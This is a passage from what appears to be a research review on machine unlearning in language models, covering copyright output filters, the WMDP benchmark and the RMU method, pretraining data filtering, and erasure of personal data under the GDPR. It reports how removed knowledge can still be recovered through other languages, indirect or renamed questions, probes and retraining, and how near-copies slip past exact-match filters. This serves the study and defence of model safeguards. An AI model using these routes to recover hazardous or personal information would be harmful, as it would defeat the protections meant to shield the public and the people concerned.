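The R-CAD technique shows how hard it is to penalise only the wording, even in a model's outputs. It looks up the blocked article and lowers the probability of every token that the article makes more likely. For an article about Steve Jobs's death, those tokens include his name and age as well as the article's own phrases. The model's score on the blocked article's facts fell from 40.5 to 5.7 when R-CAD found the right article, but the model answered as usual when R-CAD found nothing relevant.

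### Filters that block exact matches

The exact-match filter in the table is MemFree, which Ippolito and colleagues introduced in 2022. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a sequence from the blocked text. If so, the model must use its next choice. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has a similar filter that compares about 150 characters of code with public code and also catches near matches.

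Ippolito and colleagues found that blocking exact matches lets near-copies through, and Wei and colleagues found the same. When the filter blocked a token, the model often misspelled a word or added a space or line break, then continued the article. The output no longer matched the blocked sequence, but any reader would recognise it as a copy.

This fits the evidence from altered prompts and helps explain why Obliviate has to retrain the model at so many points. Russinovich and Salem found that changing about 2% of an article's tokens still left a matching stretch of 68 tokens, so a single forced deviation may not be enough to stop a model from reproducing the text.

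The filter left most of the facts intact, with a drop of about 11% for the blocked articles. It separates wording from knowledge better than unlearning does if wording means an exact string of tokens, but copyright law defines wording more broadly.

### Copying a story in new words

A model that passes all these tests could still retell a protected story. *CopyBench* (2024) scores literal and non-literal copying separately. To measure non-literal copying, it prompts a model to write an original story and counts the events and characters that story shares with an existing one. It also scores the model's fluency and its recall of facts from the source, so that a model can't do well by producing gibberish.

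*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) summarises the CopyBench results as showing that copying varies with the specificity of the prompt and the length of the output. The paper's framework, PSALM, is used to find similarities that matter under European copyright law. A judge model compares two texts on features such as narrative voice, plot and character, and scores their similarity on each feature on a five-step scale from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (near-identical).

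They trained a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights on about 500 passages by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900, in modern Dutch and English translations. The model learned to reproduce them almost perfectly. They then used NPO to unlearn about 130 of the passages:

| Measure | Original model | After training on the passages | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 0 |
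| Style and narrative voice | 0.08–0.18 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Character, plot, scenes and setting | 0.04–0.21 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |

Exact copying disappeared, but some similarity of style and story remained. Some outputs were still very similar to their sources in character or setting. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that stylistic memorisation is distinct from verbatim memorisation, and that removing one leaves traces of the other.

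The comparison with the original model is unfair, however. The original model got prompts about abstract themes, whereas the unlearned model got the training questions, which named characters, places and events from the source. Any model that follows such a prompt will write about the same people in the same situation, so the remaining similarity could come from the prompt instead of the weights. To find out how much does, the researchers would have to give the original model the same prompts. The average score is also low. It is 0.3, which means "somewhat different", so NPO evidently removed much of the style and story along with the wording. The researchers wanted to remove all of it in this case, but the result is still closer to entanglement than to clean separation.

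NPO also affected the works that the model was supposed to keep. Exact matches on the English passages fell from 100% to 55%, but similarity of style and story stayed around 0.8 or higher. Some of this gap would appear anyway, because exact matching is a much stricter test.

### Sentences derived from a forgotten novel

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, asked whether a model that appears to have forgotten a novel has also forgotten what the novel taught it. They avoided Harry Potter because so much other English text discusses it, and chose a fantasy novel published after their main model's original training data ended. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to make it unlearn the chosen novel.

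According to a standard test, the model had forgotten some of the fan fiction much less than the rest. The less a sentence resembled sentences in the novel, as measured by the model's own activations, the less the unlearning seemed to have affected it. But the model had also been trained directly on the fan fiction, which the unlearning did not target, so this part of the study provides little evidence about knowledge derived from the novel.

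In the main experiment, which was more careful, Jia and colleagues trained a copy of the model further on the text to be forgotten and generated sentences that this training had made more probable. They rephrased these sentences repeatedly and kept about 100 that were fluent, still related and far enough from the original. Then they ran seven standard unlearning tests on both sets of sentences, using three models, two unlearning methods and three kinds of text (the novel, toxic comments and weapons-related biology).

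The two sets differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1% of comparisons. The effect was much stronger for the novel, where the derived sentences looked less forgotten by at least that margin in 38 of 42 comparisons. It was weaker for the other two kinds of text, where the derived sentences looked more forgotten in some tests.

Jia and colleagues call this an illusion of erasure, because they think unlearning for copyright should remove whatever a model derived from the work. Copyright law doesn't require that much. Forgetting the novel is enough if the derived sentences the model can still produce contain only ideas, but those sentences may be non-literal copies if they reproduce the novel's characters and plot. The experiment doesn't distinguish these cases.

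The study also lacks a control model that never read the novel. A language model wrote the derived sentences, and the researchers kept only fluent ones, so any similar model might assign them fairly high probability. Some of what looks like surviving knowledge of the novel could be a general ability to write fantasy. Still, the result shows that a model can pass a test of forgetting that uses only the book's original sentences, even when closely related text is largely unaffected.

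### Which predictions held

The results so far count against the prediction that removing recitation must damage the model. Obliviate suppressed recitation in four models with little loss on general benchmarks, as did the smallest of Eichin and colleagues' targeted edits. Older unlearning methods do cause damage, but they harm unrelated knowledge about as much as knowledge of the target text, which suggests that they are poorly targeted.

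The alternative prediction, that the text stays recoverable, could still be correct. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that memorised wording survives alignment training, and that models link it internally to descriptions of plot. Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, isn't designed to remove text, so this doesn't show that Obliviate would fail in the same way. But the link between plot and wording is evidence against the idea that a model stores them entirely separately.

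The Harry Potter scores in MUSE are the best support for the view that models store meaning separately from wording. The wording disappeared and most of the knowledge remained, but the scores measure only outputs. The graded view also fits most of the results, including those of the loss-curvature edit. Its most distinctive prediction, that obscure facts about a book should disappear before famous ones, hasn't been tested here. On the view that only outputs can settle the matter, removing exact wording isn't enough, and the near-copies that get past filters support this. The evidence that plot and style survive unlearning is weaker than it looks, because the prompts were mismatched and controls were missing.

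A better experiment would build on the paired models that Huang and colleagues used. A researcher could take a new novel that nobody has discussed online and prepare three copies of one model. She would train the first on the novel and the second on detailed summaries that share none of its phrasing, and leave the third unchanged. After applying Obliviate to the first copy, she would ask all three about the plot, using several phrasings and a second language. She would also ask about minor details that the novel mentions only once.

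If the model stores meaning separately from wording, the edited copy should answer questions about the story as well as it did before the edit. If the graded view is right, it should lose mainly minor details. If its knowledge of the plot depends on the same components as recitation, it should lose much of that knowledge as well, and more than it would from random damage that does equal harm to its general ability. The edited copy should also be tested with altered prompts and after further training on unrelated fiction. Neither would supply the missing sentences, so if the copy recited them again, the edit had only suppressed them.

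The summary-trained copy would also help the researcher assess non-literal copying. The researcher could give all the copies the same prompts for new stories and compare the results with the novel. If the edited copy's stories were no closer to the novel than the summary-trained copy's, the remaining similarity would be of a kind that a model can acquire without training on the author's sentences.

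## Hazardous knowledge: can a subject be removed in every wording?

Removing hazardous knowledge is the reverse of the copyright task. A paraphrase does as much harm as the original, so blocking particular sentences achieves very little. The developer needs to remove the content in every wording, language and question format while keeping the related ordinary science.

If models store meaning separately from wording, a well-aimed edit should remove a subject in every wording. If they use the same general machinery for everything, the edit should either leave the subject recoverable or also remove knowledge of neighbouring science. The graded view predicts partial success, with the edit carrying over better to similar wordings and related languages than to distant ones. Those who think separation must be built in expect an edit to a finished model to do little more than suppress the subject,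 and would instead control what the model learns. The output-based view is mainly about copyright, but its counterpart here is to check each answer for forbidden content.

### Scrambling the activations

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from models. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first release had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and the published version has 3,668. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information but not itself dangerous. As a check, the researchers withheld 122 biosecurity questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

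Most of the unlearning methods described so far change the probabilities of output tokens. The researchers' own method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), belongs to another group in the classification by Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, because its training objective concerns activations. Let *M*(*t*) be the activation for token *t* at a chosen layer of the model being edited, and *M*₀(*t*) the activation at the same layer of an unedited copy. RMU uses two losses:

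*L*_forget = average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over tokens of hazardous text

*L*_retain = average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖² over tokens of ordinary text

RMU minimises *L*_forget + α*L*_retain, where α sets how much the second loss counts. The vector **u** has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and multiplying it by the constant *c* gives a large target. Suppose activations had only two numbers, **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 20. The first loss then pushes the activations for every hazardous token towards (12, 16), whatever the token means, so later layers receive a strong signal that carries almost no information. The second loss holds the activations for ordinary text in place. RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

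The researchers tested RMU on three open models of the time. The table gives accuracy before and after, in per cent, and guessing would score 25:

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The researchers tried three older methods on Zephyr, and these removed less of the hazardous knowledge and did more damage to the model's general knowledge. One of them left the biosecurity score at 59.5% and cut the general knowledge score to 44.7%.

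RMU's training data consisted of biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, and didn't include the WMDP questions. The loss of accuracy therefore carried over from continuous text to multiple-choice questions, as one would expect if the model processes a subject similarly in different forms.

The edit also harmed neighbouring subjects. Zephyr kept most of its college biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security. This was partly due to the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and computing for it, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because texts too close to the forget set taught the model some of what the edit was supposed to remove. As a result, nothing in the training distinguished hazardous virology from ordinary virology. The researchers didn't apply RMU to chemistry because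 they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage.

### Does RMU respond to the subject or to its vocabulary?

Later work suggests that RMU depends on particular words more than these results imply. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that models edited with RMU can misbehave when a harmless question contains a single word from the forget set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations indiscriminately, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge may overlap in them.

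RMU can also fail when a question lacks the expected words. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, used it to make Llama 3.1 8B forget facts about invented authors. One such fact was that the father of an author named Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. The model produced nonsense when the question named her, but answered correctly when the question described her as a Taiwanese author known for books on leadership. Across a set of such indirect questions, RMU reduced leakage by only 6.7%. RMU wasn't designed to remove isolated facts about people, so it may do better on a whole scientific subject with a distinctive vocabulary. But WMDP questions use that vocabulary too, so a good WMDP score doesn't show that the edit would work on questions that avoid it.

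*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biosecurity questions right. A model that knew no virology but could still read the questions might use such shortcuts, yet the RMU models scored 31–34%. This suggests that RMU disrupted their reading of the questions as well as, or instead of, deleting facts. The edited Yi model also produced gibberish when Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would make it answer, which supports this interpretation, though they tried only one question from each of two subjects.

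### Other question formats

Unlearning often fails to carry over to other forms of the same question. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls this form-dependent bias. In its tests on facts about 200 well-known people, unlearning removed the facts in the form used for unlearning but left them largely intact in other forms, such as fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions.

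*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) is closer to the problem of hazardous knowledge because it tested the unlearning of scientific claims. Models made many more errors on the exact questions used in unlearning than on rephrased versions. Unlearning also had less effect on multiple-choice questions than on questions asking whether a given reason explains a given claim. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that standard unlearning suppresses the sentence pattern of an answer more than the key fact in it, which may explain failures like these.

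Calderon and colleagues provide some evidence that models don't simply store each fact in the form in which they learned it. They asked 13 ordinary models about facts from Wikipedia, once in wording close to the article and once in more natural wording. In 104 statistical comparisons, they found no significant difference in overall performance, though Faghih and colleagues found that individual answers can still change with the phrasing. If recall favours one wording only after unlearning, the unlearning method has probably trained the model to block certain questions.

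### Other languages

Removing a subject across languages is a harder test than removing it across paraphrases. The translation experiments found that models share representations of common concepts across languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) points out that if facts in different languages also depend on overlapping weights, making a model forget a fact in one language may make it forget that fact in the others, though imperfect overlap would leave traces in those languages.

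Researchers have mostly found that knowledge unlearned in one language remains at least partly accessible in others. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that the effects of unlearning are largely confined to one language, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested 174 combinations of language and script and found that unlearning in one language blocked access to the knowledge equally well in fewer than 20% of the others. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that forgetting across languages is often incomplete, uneven and asymmetric.

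*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found more transfer between languages that share a script or belong to the same family. Transfer was also asymmetric, depending on how much of each language was in the model's original training data. Some of the variation between languages exists before any unlearning. In one test, a Gemma 2 model that had learned new facts in English scored 97 when questioned in English, 86 in German and 47 in Russian. A low score in Russian after unlearning may therefore mean only that the facts never fully transferred to Russian. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* likewise found that the languages to which knowledge had spread most in training also tended to show the largest drops.

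This fits the graded view well. It is also compatible with the view that models store meaning separately, because an edit trained on English text may block only the route from English questions to a shared store. That could explain why the model that had apparently forgotten Harry Potter still identified Snape in Russian. But it shows that a shared store, if there is one, doesn't automatically make unlearning work in every language.

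### Suppressed or removed?

A model that answers in Russian after unlearning in English still stores the information. If the model fails every question tested, it is much harder to tell whether the information is gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the model may only stop giving the information in response to ordinary prompts, its internal representations of the information may be weaker, or no trace may remain in either its outputs or its representations. The survey describes the third as an open challenge and places most gradient-based methods in the first group. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, treats suppression as a legitimate goal because complete removal may require changing all of a model's weights and could make the model less useful.

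A model's failure to answer questions is weak evidence that knowledge was removed, since even the unedited models that Calderon and colleagues tested couldn't readily recall everything they stored. In some model families, this recall failure becomes more common as models get larger. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but not recalled without reasoning rose to as much as 40%. Reasoning first recovered many stored facts, but only 5–20% of those the models hadn't stored. Testing an unlearned model without letting it reason may therefore miss much of what it still stores.

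The direction of the question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when a question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. Reversed questions were no longer harder when the models could pick the answer from a list.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a similar gap between producing and recognising an answer. They taught invented facts to eight open models, then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models soon lost much of their ability to state the original facts, but their ability to judge whether statements of those facts were true declined more slowly and stayed higher. When the researchers taught the models a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. These experiments did not involve unlearning, but they suggest that a test which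 only asks a model to state a fact could miss knowledge that the model would still use to confirm or reject someone else's statement.

Researchers can also look for the information in the model's activations with a probe, a small separate model trained to read them. Li and colleagues trained simple probes to use the activations of RMU models to choose among the four answers to each WMDP question. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which counts as evidence of removal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) used stronger probes, which started as copies of the unlearned model's output stage and learned to write the answers out. Across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, including WMDP, it concludes that current methods mainly stop the output stage from responding to the information and leave it in the activations. A powerful probe might, however, learn some of the subject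 during training or guess from general knowledge. The 2026 study tested its probes on questions held out from training, which guards against simple copying, but the best control would be to apply the same probe to a model that had never learned the subject.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used a different kind of probe, which detects a general sign of memorisation. They trained it on the activations for several memorised passages and tested it on another. The probe could still identify the passage as memorised after five published unlearning methods, and even after they had trained the model to imitate one that had never memorised the text. This shows that the model retains a trace of having learned the passage, but that trace may not be enough to reconstruct the content.

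A third test is whether the knowledge comes back easily, and unlearned knowledge has often returned after further training.

### Filtering the training data

A more direct way to keep a subject out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text about biological threats filtered out and some without filtering.

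Their filter had two stages. A language model first drew up a list of specialist terms from about 24,000 papers, and the filter passed any document that didn't contain at least two of them. This cleared more than 90% of documents cheaply. A small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples, could then read the rest and decide which to remove. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model. The researchers compared two versions:

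- The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything that the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final, more specialised stage.
- The weak filter treated the main stage in the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

To limit the effect of shortcuts, the researchers removed WMDP questions that other models could answer from the list of options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options together, and measured the probability it assigned to each one. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood.

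O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and general knowledge. It is less clear how much nearby biology the models lost. The researchers tested harmless biology with high-school and college biology questions, leaving out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the hazardous questions. That is a reasonable way to avoid counting the intended effect as damage, but the test can't detect the kind of loss that RMU caused in introductory virology. The researchers also acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

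The researchers also rewrote the hazardous papers to contain false information and trained models on them, expecting this to reduce the models' knowledge further. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the field's concepts to exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, the score partly measures familiarity with a subject's language, and a small change in the score is weak evidence of a change in factual knowledge.

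In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained pairs of models on the same number of documents. One model in each pair was trained on data filtered to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. This drop was small, but since chance is 25%, it removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. None of the tests of harmless abilities showed a significant drop at this setting. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, so the boundary between harmful and harmless text is partly a matter of degree in the training data too.

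The same experiments show how much a filter depends on the form of the text. Chen and colleagues developed their classifiers on documents that a language model had written in answer to harmful and harmless questions. A large model following written instructions classified these most accurately, but running it on all the training data would have taken too much compute. When they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the combined filter slightly *raised* the hazardous score. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

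*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens, rather than whole documents, can control what a model learns at reasonable cost, even when the labels contain errors. Selective gradient masking also tolerates labelling errors, by confining knowledge of the subject to weights that the developer can delete. Companies have begun to filter their own training data, though they disclose little about it. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the data for an open-weight model.

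### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Although they had not learned the facts, they could read scientific English because of everything else in their training data.

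This is good evidence that knowledge of a subject can be separated from the general ability to understand text about it. That separation is also a weakness for a developer, particularly if the model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the text through a search tool could also read it without the model, which limits the extra danger. They also see a possible benefit, since a company could keep hazardous knowledge in a database and open it only to trusted users. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented models from using the abstracts by disrupting activations on harmful text, much as RMU does. None of the safeguards they tested, alone or combined, withstood every kind of attack.

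Another option is to check what the model writes. In Kim and colleagues' system, the model first drafts an answer, and the system searches a list of forbidden facts for those most similar to the question and the draft. An add-on to the model then checks whether the draft reveals any of them and, if so, rewrites it. On the indirect questions about invented authors, this reduced leakage by 69.2%, about ten times as much as RMU did. Because the draft usually contains the forbidden fact itself, the check depends less on how the question was worded. Like any output filter, though, it protects only a model that a company runs itself. The list of forbidden facts is also harder to write for a branch of virology than for a few hundred invented authors.

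### Comparing an edited model with an ignorant one

Of the five predictions, the prediction that separation must be built in has held up best. Filtering kept a subject out of a model more thoroughly than the available edits removed it, with little measured damage. But this is also the easiest way for a prediction to succeed, because a filtered model has nothing to separate. The prediction that edits would harm neighbouring science or leave the subject recoverable has also mostly held, though the success of filtering shows that a model can be good at most other things without knowing hazardous virology. The graded view correctly predicted partial transfer between similar languages. Checking outputs worked better than RMU on indirect questions, but it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

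The view that models store meaning separately from wording has not had a fair test. Most of these edits were trained on text in one language or questions in one format, so nothing in the training favored a representation that all the wordings share. Dumas and colleagues isolated such representations for single words by averaging over several languages. Researchers could build an unlearning method on the same principle and test whether the model also loses the knowledge in languages not used for the edit.

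She could run the test on a harmless subject such as beekeeping. She would train one model on ordinary data and another on the same data with all text about bees filtered out, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biological threats. She would then make two copies of the first model and edit each to unlearn beekeeping, one using English text alone and the other using averages over many languages. She would ask all four models the same questions, some in technical terms and some in everyday words, in several formats and in languages not used in the edits. She would also ask about botany and other insects to measure the damage to related knowledge.

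The filtered model would be the control that the probing studies lack. If a probe could recover no more about bees from an edited copy than from the filtered model, and the copy needed as much text to relearn the subject as the filtered model needed to learn it, the edit would have removed the knowledge. If only the copy edited with multilingual averages passed both tests, that would strongly support the view that models store the subject in a form shared across wordings. If both copies failed, or passed only because the edit also removed botany, the developer would have to keep the subject out during training.

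## Personal data: can facts about a person be removed when names and wording vary?

A person is a much smaller target for removal than a branch of science, but has much closer neighbours. A woman who asks a company to make its model forget her may share a surname with her brother, an employer with her colleagues and a full name with a stranger. What the model reveals about her can also take three forms, which call for different interventions:

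| Form | Example | Where the information is | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | A telephone number | In the weights, as those characters | Filter it by its pattern, or stop the recitation |
| Fact | Her job, or an illness | In the weights, within reach of many names and wordings | Unlearn it under all of them, or retrain without it |
| Inference | Her home city, guessed from her writing | In the text the user supplies, combined with general knowledge | Alter the text, or train the model to refuse |

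A pattern search catches most telephone numbers because they are written in only a few ways. A home address is harder to catch, since "the house opposite the school" can identify it as well as a street number can.

### What European law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation to erase data about them. One ground for a request is that the organisation processed the data unlawfully (Velli, 2024). Another can be that the person has withdrawn consent. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. An organisation can comply by deleting a row from a database, but with a model it must first establish whether the weights contain personal data.

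The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, addressed this question at the Irish privacy regulator's request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). According to the opinion, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so a model isn't anonymous just because it contains no readable records. It counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, both the likelihood that someone could extract their data directly from the model and the likelihood that a query would produce it, even by accident, are insignificant.

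Regulators must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model. They may therefore accept a model as anonymous when only a company's employees can access it, but reject the same model once the company publishes it. A model designed to answer questions about particular people in its training data can't qualify as anonymous. The test resembles the functional approach that Lemley and Cooper expect American copyright courts to take, because both depend on how easily someone could extract the information.

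In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued two sets of draft guidelines. In one of them, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the board concedes that current techniques can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. When developers accidentally collect sensitive data, such as information about people's health or political opinions, the board wants them to delete it from the dataset, filter the model's outputs, and strengthen the filters if any gets through. It treats unlearning as a longer-term measure. The board took comments on the draft until October 30.

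In *Regulating the Irreversible* (Privacy World, 2026), lawyers object that filters hide the data but leave it in the weights. The board borrowed its approach to sensitive data from a court ruling on search engines, but a search engine can remove a result for one person on request, and anyone can check that it has done so. The objection is strongest for models with public weights. When a company hosts the model, a filter does make a query less likely to produce the data.

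### Two hundred invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), the best-known early test of whether models can forget people. They reasoned that people who appear in only a few documents are the most likely to ask for erasure, and that it is unclear what forgetting a former US president would mean. They therefore had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, each with a birthplace, parents' occupations, books and awards, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each one. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and a smaller model on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors.

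Because the authors don't exist, the researchers knew exactly where each model had learned about them. They could also train a control model on the remaining authors alone. To compare it with an unlearned model, they calculated a "truth ratio" for each question about a forgotten author:

*R* = average *P*(wrong answer) / *P*(reworded right answer)

Each *P* is adjusted for the length of the answer. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The model was trained on a sentence saying she "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The test uses "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" and compares it with similar sentences naming other genres. If the right answer has an adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones average 0.3, *R* is 0.5. The rewording matters because training inflates the probability of the original sentence,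 and a model that has lost only that sentence will still assign a higher probability to the right genre than to the others.

A statistical test then compares the ratios from the two models. Its *p*-value is the forgetting score, and a value below 0.05 means that the test distinguishes the unlearned model from the control.

Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including gradient ascent and training the model to say that it doesn't know. None reached 0.05 when the task was to forget two authors. Some reached it when there were more authors to forget, but their models were unusable. One answered a question about an author's plans with a phrase that ended in "running running running".

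Later methods do much better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a score of 0.99 on the two-author task. Its method trains a helper model to remember the authors, then subtracts the helper's output scores from the original model's. However, two authors supply only 40 questions, and such a small test can easily miss a difference between two models. The method also leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so the 0.99 reflects a change in outputs, not removal of the facts.

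*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. When Maini and colleagues built TOFU, they told GPT-4 to put in every question the full name of the author it was about. The benchmark therefore varies the wording of answers but never the name, so a method could score well by teaching the model to react to the name alone.

### Asking without the name

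Kim and colleagues' indirect questions about invented authors exposed this weakness in RMU, and RedirectQA showed that even unedited models may answer correctly when a question uses one name but fail when it uses another. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) offers a possible reason. After an unlearning step, Llama 3.1 8B's loss rose by an average of 0.0093 on proper nouns and 0.0040 on common nouns. If names are easier to unlearn than descriptions, a method may break the link between a person's name and the facts about them but leave much of that information in the model.

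*ShadowBench* (November 2026) tested unlearning with questions that avoid the person's name. The researchers used NPO, with an added penalty for drifting from the original model, to make the model unlearn figures from technology, sport and entertainment. With well-known figures, the model often worked out the forbidden name as it reasoned and used it to get from one fact to the next, and the benchmark's measure of this was above 74%. With obscure figures, that measure fell to zero, but the model still answered 60–90% of questions correctly.

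The researchers conclude that facts about obscure people remain linked to one another even when the model can't produce the name. Someone who knows a man's town and employer might therefore obtain his other details without naming him. This matters legally because the GDPR also covers data that identifies someone indirectly. However, some answers may be guessable from the clues alone, so the model's accuracy is most informative when compared with that of a model that never learned about the person.

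Other researchers have widened the range of questions. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) describes an audit that refers to people by nicknames, stage names, partial names and descriptions, or asks the model to identify a person from clues. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) studies the problem in models that also process images, using invented people with evidence about them in both text and pictures. It warns that some untested route might still reveal what a model appears to have forgotten.

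Most unlearning methods train on a list, but no list can include every way to reach a fact about a person. Qiu and colleagues explain that developers usually turn a request to forget a person into a set of texts about that person, and then unlearn those texts. This doesn't directly train the model to forget any name or fact that the set omits.

### Damage to related people

Making a model forget one person can also worsen its answers about others. In one of the TOFU experiments, Llama 2 7B was trained to forget ten invented authors. As its answers about them got worse, its answers about the other invented authors also worsened sharply, while its answers about real authors suffered less and its general knowledge hardly changed. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign of entanglement. These other invented authors had no personal connection to the forgotten ones, but the model had learned about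 all of them together and in the same format. The damage may therefore depend more on shared training and format than on how closely the people are related.

Relatives pose a further difficulty because some facts are about two people. If Reid Perry asks a developer to forget him, his father's name is a fact about Reid, but also about his father, who may not have asked to be forgotten. An edit can't both delete the relationship and leave everything about the father unchanged. The developer has to decide which result is right before anyone can measure whether the edit worked.

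### Removing one address exposes another

Developers can avoid these problems by retraining the model without the person's data. Qiu and colleagues describe a family of methods based on SISA, which reduces the computation needed by training on the data in separate parts and saving versions of the model along the way. When someone asks for erasure, the developer retrains from a saved version that wasn't trained on that person's data. This guarantees that the new model was never trained on the data, but developers must set up the method before the original training.

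Even retraining a model without some people's data can expose other people. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the company Enron into Wikipedia text, each exactly once. They fine-tuned models on the result, mainly the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 XL. They then prompted a model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and recorded every training address it wrote. After deleting those addresses from the data, they fine-tuned the base model again and repeated the same prompts. The new model revealed addresses that the old one hadn't. It took four rounds before the prompts yielded no more addresses.

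Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses in all five trials, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the additional exposure. The newly exposed addresses were already unusually predictable for the original model. The experiments used greedy decoding, which gives only one continuation per prompt, so removing the most likely address may let the next most likely one appear.

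Adding people to the training data also puts others at risk. When the researchers doubled the number of addresses and let the model choose among several likely tokens, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Addresses that had been in the data from the start became up to about 7.5 times as extractable. In another experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only after later training on other text. When the researchers removed text containing matching names from that later training, only ten of the 177 became extractable.

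The model may have guessed some of these email addresses instead of memorizing them. Borkar and colleagues count an address as extracted whenever it appears in both the training data and the output, and a model that has learned a company's address format could produce john.williams correctly from the name alone. The person loses privacy either way, but deleting the address from the data would not prevent the guess. The study covers only email addresses. The researchers expect other personal details to behave similarly but haven't shown this.

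The results create a practical problem under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, which requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the data. After each erasure, a developer would have to test again for everyone else.

### Attributes that the model infers

A model can also infer and reveal a fact about a person that it never learned. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this turn.

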